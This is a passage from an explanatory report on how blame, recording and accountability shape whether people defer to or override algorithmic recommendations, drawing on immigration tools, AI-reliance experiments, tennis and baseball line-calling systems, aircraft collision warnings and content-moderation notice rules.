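Albright points out that ICE's predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations, so officers may have detained more people partly because the tool's risk predictions had changed. The study is good evidence that officials respond to how an agency designs its tool, but it can't show how much of the response was due to fear of blame.

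### Explaining only the rejections

The penalty for departing from a recommendation can also simply be extra paperwork. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which action caseworkers should consider next. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024), based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

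Privacy International sees both rules as pressure to accept recommendations, particularly for staff with backlogs and targets. The duty to explain does add that pressure. The effect of the longer window is less clear, because it leaves a rejection open to challenge for longer but also makes a mistaken one easier to correct, which could make caseworkers less nervous about rejecting.

According to the *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK information law, the Home Office said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations from its IPIC tool and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because a caseworker must still enter it in another system. The department added that IPIC only suggests which cases to prioritise and doesn't recommend whether to grant an application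 or bail. Privacy International had read training materials that mention bail conditions, deportations and the settlement scheme for EU citizens, and concluded that the tool's reach was wider. The ICO accepted the department's account, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold documents, not on whether caseworkers felt free to disagree.

The absence of targets should reassure a caseworker who fears that managers are counting her rejections, but it doesn't make rejecting any quicker. Suppose wrongly rejecting a recommendation and wrongly accepting one each give her a loss of 1. She should reject whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If explaining a rejection adds a loss of 0.25 in time and trouble, she will reject only when she is at least 62.5 per cent sure the recommendation is wrong.

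The effect is worse if she rarely faces consequences for wrong acceptances, which is plausible when migrants don't know that the tool played a part in their case. If the penalty for a wrong acceptance is only 0.3, she needs to be 77 per cent sure that a recommendation is wrong before she rejects it, and 96 per cent sure if she also has to explain the rejection.

Kentucky's judges also had to explain only their departures, and they still departed in about half of the cases. The hospital staff who overrode most blood pressure alerts had to pick a reason too. So requiring reasons only for departures doesn't inevitably make people defer, and much depends on how long the reason takes to give. The question still matters at the Home Office. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), written for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, lists IPIC among the AI tools that the department is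 trialling or using.

### The insurer's answer

In 2023, families of patients who had died sued the American insurer UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, an algorithm that they say wrongly denied care after hospital stays. According to *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026), physicians had approved the care. The families allege that the company knew 90 per cent of the tool's denials were wrong and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was ongoing in April 2026.

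Even if UnitedHealth's reply is entirely accurate, how freely the reviewers decided depends on what would happen to a reviewer who departed from the prediction. An employer could, for example, discipline staff for approving longer stays than an algorithm predicted. Like paperwork, this penalty would apply even to correct overrides, so a reviewer who was certain that her patient needed another week would still have a reason to defer.

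If the 90 per cent figure comes from appeals, it covers only the few patients who challenged a denial, and they probably had stronger cases than those who didn't.

### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate, the obvious figure to request in disputes like these, doesn't show people's motives or how often they accepted recommendations they disagreed with. Suppose an immigration office discloses that its caseworkers reject 2 of every 100 recommendations. If they privately disagreed with only those 2, they never deferred, but if they disagreed with 20, they deferred 18 times.

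An average can also hide differences between people. If one caseworker rejected a fifth of her recommendations and nine others rejected none, the average would be the same 2 per cent.

The ICE study shows that the rate at which officials follow recommendations can barely change while their decisions change a great deal. After the agency removed the tool's option to recommend release, officers followed its detention recommendations only slightly less often than before, yet releases halved. In Kentucky, the recommendation changed thousands of decisions even though judges departed from it about half the time.

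Albright learned more than an override rate could show because the recommendation changed while the risk score stayed the same. The election study made a similar comparison, with scrutiny changing under the same algorithmic advice. The Home Office could test its duty to explain rejections by dropping it for a random selection of teams. If those teams then rejected more recommendations, the duty had been deterring some rejections, and reviewing the extra ones would show whether they were sound.

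## When being observed improves judgment or reduces reliance on AI

Scrutiny can make people rely less on AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers in the United States and found that they followed an AI less often, and made more mistakes, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. But bail judges facing an election followed an algorithm's advice more closely, which suggests that scrutiny can also make people defer.

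### Relying less on AI when an employer can see it

The workers took the job through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each labelled 50 blurred photographs, choosing from 16 options such as a bear, a boat or an oven. An AI that was right 85 per cent of the time then gave its own answer. If the two answers differed, the worker could keep the original or switch to the AI's. The job paid $10, and an HR specialist's scores would help decide which 30 per cent of the workers to invite back for $20.

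Almog told a third of the workers that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The rest learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew the specialist was looking for the people who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so nobody had an official reason to use the AI less.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
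|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the two answers differed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The small difference in the first row could easily be chance. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but weren't noticeably more accurate. They also didn't get better at choosing which of the AI's answers to reject. When Almog took the other group's results and cancelled 14 per cent of their switches at random, their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by the workers who knew they were being observed.

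The workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from people like themselves. Almog later rehired some of them and asked 93 to score other workers' profiles. They added about 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 for each percentage point of reliance on the AI. Three extra switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did, even though the scorers earned more if they were paired with an accurate worker.

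However, the workers overreacted to this penalty. Someone who expected to lose 0.36 points per switch should still switch whenever the AI's answer is at least 36 percentage points more likely to be right than their own. The workers made 2.7 extra mistakes for every 4.3 switches they gave up, so the AI answers they rejected were, on average, about 63 percentage points more likely to be right. If the HR specialist scored as they did, the workers would have earned better scores by ignoring that they were being observed.

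### Fear of looking unsure

People may dislike being seen to rely on AI even when it doesn't affect their pay. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did the same task and then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on whether one randomly chosen answer was correct. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average. This half switched to the AI's answer for 39.5 per cent of the images, compared with 44.0 per cent for the others, and their accuracy was 78.2 per cent, compared with 80.9 per cent. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people in this group said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 in the other group.

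The effect came mostly from participants who were not white. But the Upwork experiment, which was about twice as large, found no such difference between white and non-white participants, so the difference could be due to chance.

To find out what the Upwork workers feared, Almog let each of them choose whether the public feedback on their profile would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. Among workers whose reliance on the AI was hidden, 11.9 per cent chose confidence, compared with 25.8 per cent of those who expected the feedback to state whether they had used the AI more or less than average. This suggests they feared that heavy use of AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment. The instructions had warned them that heavy use might concern future employers, so the test may exaggerate how much they worried, but the warning didn't indicate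 which quality to defend.

Almog reassured half of the workers whose reliance on the AI was visible that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they used the AI no more than the other half. Some said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. Telling radiologists that their hospital trusts them might therefore do little to change how they respond to being observed.

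Doctors have similar reasons to worry about appearances. Almog cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

### What the record counts

Like the radiologist with the marked head scan, Almog's workers reached their own conclusion and then saw that the AI disagreed. But their log counted how often they deferred to the AI and didn't show the evaluator which correct answers they had rejected. After a missed bleed, a recorded objection does show that the radiologist rejected a correct answer. If the evaluator had instead received a list of the correct answers the workers rejected, the workers might have followed the AI more, but neither of Almog's experiments tested this.

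A hospital could create both pressures at once. In the earlier example, extra blame of 5 for a harmful override lowered the radiologist's threshold for going ahead from a 20 per cent chance of harm to 10 per cent. Suppose her colleagues can also see how often she changes a report after the AI objects, and each change costs her e in reputation. Going ahead after an objection still costs her p × 9 on average, where p is the chance of harm, but stopping now costs (1 − p) × 1 + e. She goes ahead when

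p < (1 + e) / 10

If e is 1, the radiologist's threshold returns to 20 per cent. If e is 2, it rises to 30 per cent and she overrides the AI too readily. The two pressures would balance only by chance. A radiologist would also lose reputation if she changed her report because the mark had helped her find a real bleed.

The balance may also depend on who reads the record. A department head who sees only monthly totals could think a radiologist relies too much on the AI, while a jury that sees one rejected warning could think she dismisses its warnings too readily.

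### Line calls in tennis

Professional tennis shows how experts respond when a machine can publicly correct them. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. The result appears on a screen in the stadium and overturns a mistaken call. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares 109 matches without challenges to 589 matches with them. Calls from before the change could be checked too, because Hawk-Eye had already recorded where balls landed at some tournaments.

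In the November 2026 version of the study, officials were more willing to call close balls "in" once players could challenge their calls. Before the change, they wrongly called "in" about 25 per cent of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and this rate rose by 8.6 percentage points afterwards. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

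This is probably because a reversed "out" call causes more trouble. If an official calls a ball "in" and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the rally has usually continued and the reversal settles who won the point. But an "out" call stops play, and the rally can't be resumed from where it stopped. If Hawk-Eye then shows the ball was in, the chair umpire must judge whether the other player could have returned it, then either award the point or have it replayed, and the players can argue about that decision.

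Among balls within 100 mm of the line, players got 33.8 per cent of mistaken "in" calls reversed but only 21.6 per cent of mistaken "out" calls. The officials shifted towards mistaken "in" calls, which were more likely to be exposed but easier to correct, so they weren't simply trying to avoid being overturned.

Knowing that Hawk-Eye would catch their errors did not seem to make them careless either. Their overall mistake rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower, a difference that could be chance. But on the hardest calls, serves landing within 20 mm of the line, their mistake rate rose by 7.3 points, from about 32 per cent.

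Taken alone, the 4.1-point fall in mistaken "out" calls could also be due to chance. The contrast between the two sides of the line is better supported, but it shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the researchers compare only tournaments they observed both with and without challenges. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the change.

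Comparisons within the same match avoid that problem. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, officials' later close calls shifted away from that type of mistake, and the shift was larger when the reversed call was "out". Formal penalties can't easily explain this, because nobody used Hawk-Eye data to grade umpires for the first couple of years. Being corrected in front of a crowd may have been enough to change how officials made calls.

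Whether the change in calling was an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Without challenges, officials were wrong on 13.9 of every 100 calls within 100 mm of the line. With challenges, 9.0 remained wrong after correction. Almog and colleagues estimate that 10.2 would have remained wrong if the officials had kept calling as they did before. But if an uncorrected wrong "in" call were more than about four times as harmful as an uncorrected wrong "out" call, the officials' response would have done more harm than good. The same could happen in medicine, where a missed bleed is far worse than a needless scan, so a hospital can't judge a recording policy by the number of mistakes alone.

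### Ball and strike calls in baseball

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls a strike when the pitch passes through the strike zone and a ball when it misses. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge the call, and cameras settle it immediately. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any challenge that succeeds.

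Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, counted 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games, and 53.6 per cent of those challenges overturned the umpire's call. Players choose which calls to challenge, so this figure is not the umpires' error rate across all calls.

When the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger strike zone on that edge for the rest of the game. They seemed to call a smaller zone after it changed a strike to a ball, but that result could be chance. The researchers found no sign of either adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game, though they couldn't rule out a small one.

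Umpires' calls also changed across the season. For the most common fastball, they called strikes on 25.0 per cent of pitches just outside the zone, down from an average of 41.9 per cent in earlier seasons. They wrongly called balls on 15.4 per cent of pitches just inside the zone, about the same as the earlier 15.3 per cent. Umpires had mostly moved the edge of the zone they called, while the consistency of their calls around that edge followed its earlier trend. For changeups, a slower pitch, wrong ball calls rose with this shift from 13.3 to 18.1 per cent. The league redefined the strike zone in the same year, so the challenges may not explain all of these changes.

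Umpires had tended to favour star batters by calling a smaller strike zone for them, and this difference also narrowed in 2026. But they still called a larger zone when the count favoured the batter and a smaller one when it favoured the pitcher.

In both sports, officials make their calls before they know what the machine will show, so they can't defer to an objection. They can, however, anticipate a correction and change which mistakes they risk making. This supports the premise that people anticipate the consequences of their errors, but it is weaker evidence about whether the radiologist will follow a mark she has already examined and rejected. Hawk-Eye also corrects a challenged mistake within moments, while a stored AI objection doesn't correct a mistake unless someone acts on it.

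### Being judged on the process or the outcome

In psychology, accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision. Lee and colleagues cite a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability can reduce or amplify biases, depending on the conditions. According to the review, people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about how they reached the decision. Almog's workers, by contrast, thought they knew what the evaluator wanted. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla similarly say that accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but warn that guessing a third party's preferences can make decisions worse.

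Process accountability means being judged on how a decision was reached, and outcome accountability means being judged on how it turned out. A reviewer concerned with process would ask the radiologist whether she examined the marked region, what she saw there, and why she thought it was an artefact. The reviewer would judge her answers the same way whether or not the patient turned out to have a bleed. A reviewer concerned with outcomes would ask only whether she missed a bleed.

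The experiments don't support a simple rule that process accountability reduces automation bias and outcome accountability makes it worse. In *Automation*, Skitka describes a flight simulation in which students monitored gauges and a map with help from an automated aid. Although they knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges never did, they followed an average of 3.9 of the aid's 6 wrong instructions. They also missed an average of 2.4 of the 6 events the aid failed to announce, while students working without it missed 0.2.

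Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then used this kind of simulation to test accountability. In their experiment, published in 2000, participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins cites the result in an Arizona State University thesis as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

Holding participants accountable for accuracy is a form of outcome accountability, and here it helped, probably because they could not excuse an error by saying they had followed the aid. Obeying a wrong instruction counted as an error, and they could catch it by checking the gauges, which were always right. A radiologist has no such gauge, and jurors may forgive her for missing a bleed that the AI also missed. Outcome accountability seems likely to cause defensive deference when people forgive mistakes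 made by following the AI more readily than mistakes made by overriding it.

Other experiments give mixed support. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

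In *Automation Bias*, a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Perhaps having to justify themselves to an experimenter adds little for professionals who already feel responsible for their passengers.

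Process accountability can also fail if the reviewer looks at the wrong part of the process. The switching rate in Almog's experiment described how workers reached their answers, but it did not distinguish sensible switches from foolish ones. A radiologist's written reasons would be more informative if the reviewer can judge them without being influenced by what happened to the patient. The experiment with fetal heart traces suggests that this is difficult when an injury prompted the review.

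## Cockpit warnings, flight recorders and protection from punishment

People may fear a record only because it could lead to punishment. In hospitals, the effect of being recorded is hard to separate from the threat of punishment, because the same file can help staff learn from an error or help a patient sue them. The two are easier to separate in aviation, because airliners record the crew's actions and many of the aircraft's warnings, and many countries limit how employers, regulators and courts can use the recordings.

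### How a collision warning works

Most airliners carry TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. It works independently of air traffic controllers and is a last resort when they have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

1. TCAS signals the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to estimate how soon each aircraft will come closest.
2. Typically 20 to 48 seconds before that point, it issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. As an ACAS II Bulletin explains, they must still follow the controller's instructions.
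3. Typically 15 to 35 seconds before that point, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their advisories so that they don't send both aircraft the same way.
4. The pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds and tell the controller as soon as they can.
5. When TCAS announces that the aircraft is clear of conflict, they return to the controller's instructions.

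A resolution advisory resembles a recorded objection when it contradicts the controller's instructions to the crew. The transponder can send details of the advisory to radar stations, which creates a record outside the aircraft.

### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone aboard. The US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, lists 69 people on the Tupolev and two on the Boeing.

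Learmount, a journalist at FlightGlobal, describes the sequence from the flight recorders and controllers' tapes. The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend on the controller's instruction when TCAS advised them to climb. In the transcript published by the BFU, Germany's accident investigator, one pilot says, "It says 'climb'", and another replies, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. Seven seconds after the advisory, the controller repeated the instruction, which may have confirmed the crew's decision to descend.

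The Boeing's crew had followed their own advisory to descend. SKYbrary's *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, points out that controllers don't know about an advisory unless a pilot tells them, and the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs. Twenty-eight seconds after its first advisory, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. Eight seconds later the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead of the machine's advisory, and the published exchange gives no sign that they were worried about blame. They also had conflicting guidance. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, had told pilots in its 1997 training guidance to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller (ICAO 2002). But according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a pilot's guide to TCAS called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably read as putting the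 controller first.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Boeing's pilots, who obeyed TCAS, were the only people to escape criticism entirely. Obeying may have protected them from blame, but they had also done what the system's designers intended, and the manoeuvre would have worked if the other crew had obeyed too.

### Why pilots must defer

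The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now explicitly requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path while the pilot is responding. EUROCONTROL's *Inappropriate Response to RAs Seriously Degrades ACAS Safety Benefits* (2002), a safety letter from Europe's air traffic organisation, adds that the controller stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others during the manoeuvre.

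Policy requires deference here, and the deference is warranted. In models, TCAS removes about 95 per cent of the risk of a mid-air collision if pilots follow it. Many advisories turn out to be unnecessary, and in one set of American radar data about half came when the aircraft were safely separated in altitude. But a needless climb does little harm. If a collision is a million times as bad, a pilot should ignore an advisory only when the chance of a collision is below about one in a million, and nobody can be that sure within five seconds.

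Another reason is that TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, directing one crew to climb and the other to descend, so a pilot who overrides it also defeats the other crew's manoeuvre. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a mark on a scan doesn't make anyone else's correct decision dangerous in this way.

### How often pilots follow the advisory

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. Pilots had followed 38 per cent correctly after eight seconds under a strict method, which ignores how long a heavy aircraft takes to change direction. A second method, which allows for reaction time and acceleration, gives these results for 894 advisories to climb, descend or level off.

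| Response after 8 seconds | Climb | Descend | Level off | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 30% | 34% | 65% | 55% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 41% | 35% | 28% | 31% |
| No response | 24% | 23% | 2% | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Airbus accurately summarises this study as showing that pilots respond incorrectly to more than 40 per cent of advisories. But most of those pilots were at least moving the right way, and only about 10 per cent did nothing or did the opposite. The weak responses may reflect a lack of skill more than disagreement, and Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre through the autopilot.

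The radar data can't show why pilots didn't follow an advisory. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a summary by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports a survey of 3,800 pilots in which 15 per cent of advisories had not been followed. The main reason, given in 45 per cent of those cases, was that the pilots could see the other aircraft.

Private information normally gives an overseer a good reason to override a machine, provided it is reliable enough for the stakes. A pilot's sighting of another aircraft may not be. EASA (2013), the EU's aviation safety regulator, warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and that judging its path by eye can be misleading.

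These advisories left a record and came with a clear rule, so a pilot who feared blame should have followed them. Pilots' compliance was still mixed, which suggests, as the drug-alert figures do, that a record alone doesn't make people obey.

They may also have doubted that anyone would check. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* recommends that airlines use flight data more actively to monitor compliance and give crews feedback. IATA planned to add compliance measures to its data service for airlines in 2025. The figures could therefore have improved since the radar study, which used pre-pandemic data. The need for compliance hasn't diminished, since *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss regulator FOCA, says that advisories have been reported more often in Switzerland since 2022 than before.

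### Landing when the rules require a go-around

Pilots follow another safety rule far less often. Airlines generally require the crew to go around (abandon the landing and climb away) if the approach is unstable. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or descending too steeply when it reaches a set height, often 1,000 feet above the runway in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather.

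A study published by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2017 found that crews abandon the landing and go around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. If 35 of every 1,000 approaches are unstable, crews abandon about one and continue the other 34. Large airlines routinely analyse their flight data, so their pilots know that the aircraft is recording them when they continue an unstable approach.

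Earlier research for the foundation surveyed more than 2,300 pilots about approaches they had continued or abandoned. Those who continued tended to see less risk, talk less with their colleague about the problem, and expect little disapproval from managers. Many pilots also considered the criteria unrealistic. Going around is also risky, because crews rarely practise it in normal service and must suddenly change the aircraft's speed, direction and settings near the ground.

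The pattern resembles the way doctors routinely override drug alerts. Nearly all unstable approaches end in a safe landing, and a pilot who continues one rarely suffers for it. A go-around causes a delay, uses extra fuel and may require an awkward announcement to the passengers.

This comparison is imperfect because the pilot is breaking a general rule, and a machine may not have objected. In 2007, however, the captain of Garuda Indonesia Flight 200 continued a fast, steep approach to Yogyakarta despite repeated automatic warnings and the co-pilot's call to go around. The aircraft ran off the runway and 21 people died. An Indonesian court convicted the captain of negligence in 2009 and sentenced him to two years in prison, but a higher court later overturned the conviction. As in the model of extra blame, the penalty followed an override that ended in harm, while thousands of similar decisions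 elsewhere led to no penalty.

### How aviation protects its records

ICAO's accident investigation rules restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings for other purposes. A country may release a recording only if its designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely damage to future investigations. US law prohibits the national accident investigation agency from publishing the audio but allows it to publish relevant parts of a transcript.

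Different protections cover routine flight data. At many airlines, only a designated gatekeeper, often a member of the pilots' union, can connect an event to a pilot's name. The FAA has agreed not to use data from approved monitoring programmes to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

Confidential reporting collects what recorders miss, such as what a pilot thought was happening. NASA has run the US scheme since 1976 and removes names from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and meets other conditions. This gives pilots some protection from blame, whereas a radiologist who writes down her doubts may only give a lawyer more evidence.

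Under a "just culture", organisations don't punish people for honest errors that are reasonable given their training and experience, but do punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. The EU adopted this principle in its 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents, which bars employers from penalising staff over a reported event unless the person acted wilfully or showed a severe disregard for an obvious risk. In hard cases near that boundary, someone must still decide whether an override was an honest misjudgement or reckless.

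The best-known evidence that protection increases reporting comes from Denmark. After a 2001 law guaranteed confidentiality and freedom from punishment, reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity alone doesn't explain the increase. The figures count reports and don't measure whether controllers made better decisions or became more willing to override a machine.

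Punishment can discourage reporting. Dutch prosecutors charged controllers over a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, in which an airliner had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was crossing the runway. Controllers reportedly filed about half as many incident reports afterwards. This is one case without a comparison group, but a drop is what one would expect if controllers feared prosecution.

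Prosecutors can also obtain protected recordings. In 2015 a Scottish court ordered investigators to give prosecutors the recorder from a helicopter that had crashed off Shetland two years earlier, killing four people. The judge held that the public interest in investigating the deaths outweighed the harm from disclosure. Employers can weaken protection too. American Airlines' reporting programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the company and the pilots' union failed to agree on how much it should protect pilots from discipline.

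A pilot therefore can't count on secrecy after a fatal accident. The protections work best for the many events that harm nobody, which also provide most of the evidence about justified overrides.

### Blame for the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) complicates the first premise, that people blame overseers more for overriding a machine than for agreeing with it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, and this protects the technology's reputation.

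Elish's aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

The stall warning then became misleading. The aircraft's nose was at such an extreme angle to the airflow that the computer rejected the readings and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A reviewer who only counted ignored warnings would miss this.

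The French investigators described a combination of causes, including the crew's responses and training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems. Elish argues that American news coverage concentrated on the pilots and gave less attention to the faulty type of sensor, which Airbus had already begun replacing, though not yet on this aircraft. The pilots had also spent much of their careers monitoring automation, so they had little practice for when it stopped.

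The automation had handed control back to this crew, so they were not choosing whether to follow or override a correct recommendation. Two of Elish's other cases are closer to that choice. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, misleading instruments convinced operators that there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Newspapers attributed the accident to human error, and the operators took the blame for overriding the machine.

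In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian properly, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. But press coverage soon turned to the driver, who took the blame for not overriding the car in time. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

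So following a machine doesn't always protect people from blame. But Elish's cases can't show whether mistakenly following a machine attracts more blame than mistakenly contradicting it, because nobody observed how the public would have judged the same accident after the opposite choice. The malpractice experiments made that comparison and found more blame for contradicting the AI.

Elish also accepts that operators don't always become crumple zones. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed a computer error. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. A recorded AI objection makes it harder for an overseer to claim they could not have known about a problem, because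 the record shows that somebody was warned.

### What differs outside the cockpit

TCAS has a narrow task, and engineers can test it against millions of simulated encounters before regulators approve it. A hospital's AI may have less reliable evidence behind it, particularly for unusual patients, so a rule that clinicians automatically defer to it would be harder to justify.

Pilots also rehearse their response to warnings, though not always thoroughly. According to SKYbrary's summary of the pilot survey, crews train for some of the more demanding advisories, which require them to cross the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30 per cent of the time. Few radiologists or caseworkers get even that much practice at disagreeing with a machine under realistic conditions.

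The largest difference is that pilots share the danger with their passengers. Suppose a pilot counts a needless go-around as a loss of 1 and a crash as a loss of 1,000, because a crash could kill the pilot too. The pilot should then go around if the chance of a crash is above 0.0999 per cent. If crashing after ignoring a warning adds 5 in blame, that threshold falls only to 0.0994 per cent. In the earlier example, where the radiologist's loss from a harm was only 4, the same blame halved her threshold.

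## Flags and notices in content moderation

Unlike a pilot, a website suffers little of the harm from its mistakes. When it wrongly keeps or removes a post, the harm falls mostly on the post's author or the people it targets. But the website can lose its legal protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host that has received a clear enough complaint about illegal material can no longer claim that it didn't know about it.

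### How a notice creates legal knowledge

Hosts are companies, such as social networks, that store material for their users. The Digital Services Act (DSA) calls a complaint about illegal content a notice. Articles 6 and 16 of the DSA work together (Council of the EU, 2022).

1. Article 6 protects a host from liability for a user's illegal post if the host doesn't actually know about it. Against a claim for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent.
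2. Anyone can send a notice. Under Article 16, the host must make it easy for senders to give their reasons, the post's exact web address, their name and email address, and a statement that they believe in good faith that the notice is accurate. People who report child sexual abuse material can leave out their name.
3. The notice gives the host actual knowledge if a diligent host could recognise from it that the post is illegal "without a detailed legal examination".
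4. The host then keeps its protection only if it acts quickly to remove the post or block access to it.
5. The host must tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision.

A host that loses this protection is not automatically liable, because other EU or national law decides whether it is responsible for the post.

A host that has received a clear notice can't claim it didn't know about the problem, and neither can an overseer after an AI's objection is recorded. But a notice has this effect only if it makes the illegality clear, so a host can reject a vague or legally doubtful one and stay protected from liability. By contrast, a hospital's file may keep the software's mark on a scan even if the evidence for the mark was weak. The sender of a notice also vouches for it personally, which software can't do.

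A host can also gain knowledge through its own searches for illegal content. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose its protection just because it searches in good faith, but that rule doesn't settle whether an automated flag counts as knowledge if nobody has read it.

These rules give a host a strong reason to remove doubtful posts. Suppose a post earns the host €0.10, and leaving it up after a notice would cost €1,000 if it proved illegal. A host that cared only about money would remove the post if the chance that it was illegal was above one in 10,000.

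### What hosts do with doubtful copyright notices

American copyright law has used a similar system since 1998. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. Most services said they removed material when they were unsure whether a claim was valid, and four complied with every request. A service that leaves up infringing material risks damages of up to $150,000 per work, and one service described each decision to reject a notice as "betting the company". Someone who sends a fraudulent notice owes only the losses that the victim can prove.

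At another service, a small team reviews every notice by hand. If the material looks like fair use, which copyright law allows without permission, the staff sometimes ask the sender to withdraw the notice. If the sender refuses, the staff remove the material anyway. This is a clear case of defensive deference, because the staff remove material they think is probably lawful in order to avoid liability. Services with few notices and loyal users were more willing to refuse to remove material.

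Urban and colleagues also checked a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from 2013, nearly all of them sent to Google's web search. In 4.2 per cent, the material clearly did not match the copyrighted work. For example, one request about a song by the singer Usher pointed to the film *House of Usher*. Overall, 28.4 per cent raised clear questions about their validity. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, the figure was 70.2 per cent, or 36.8 per cent after excluding one person who sent more than half of them.

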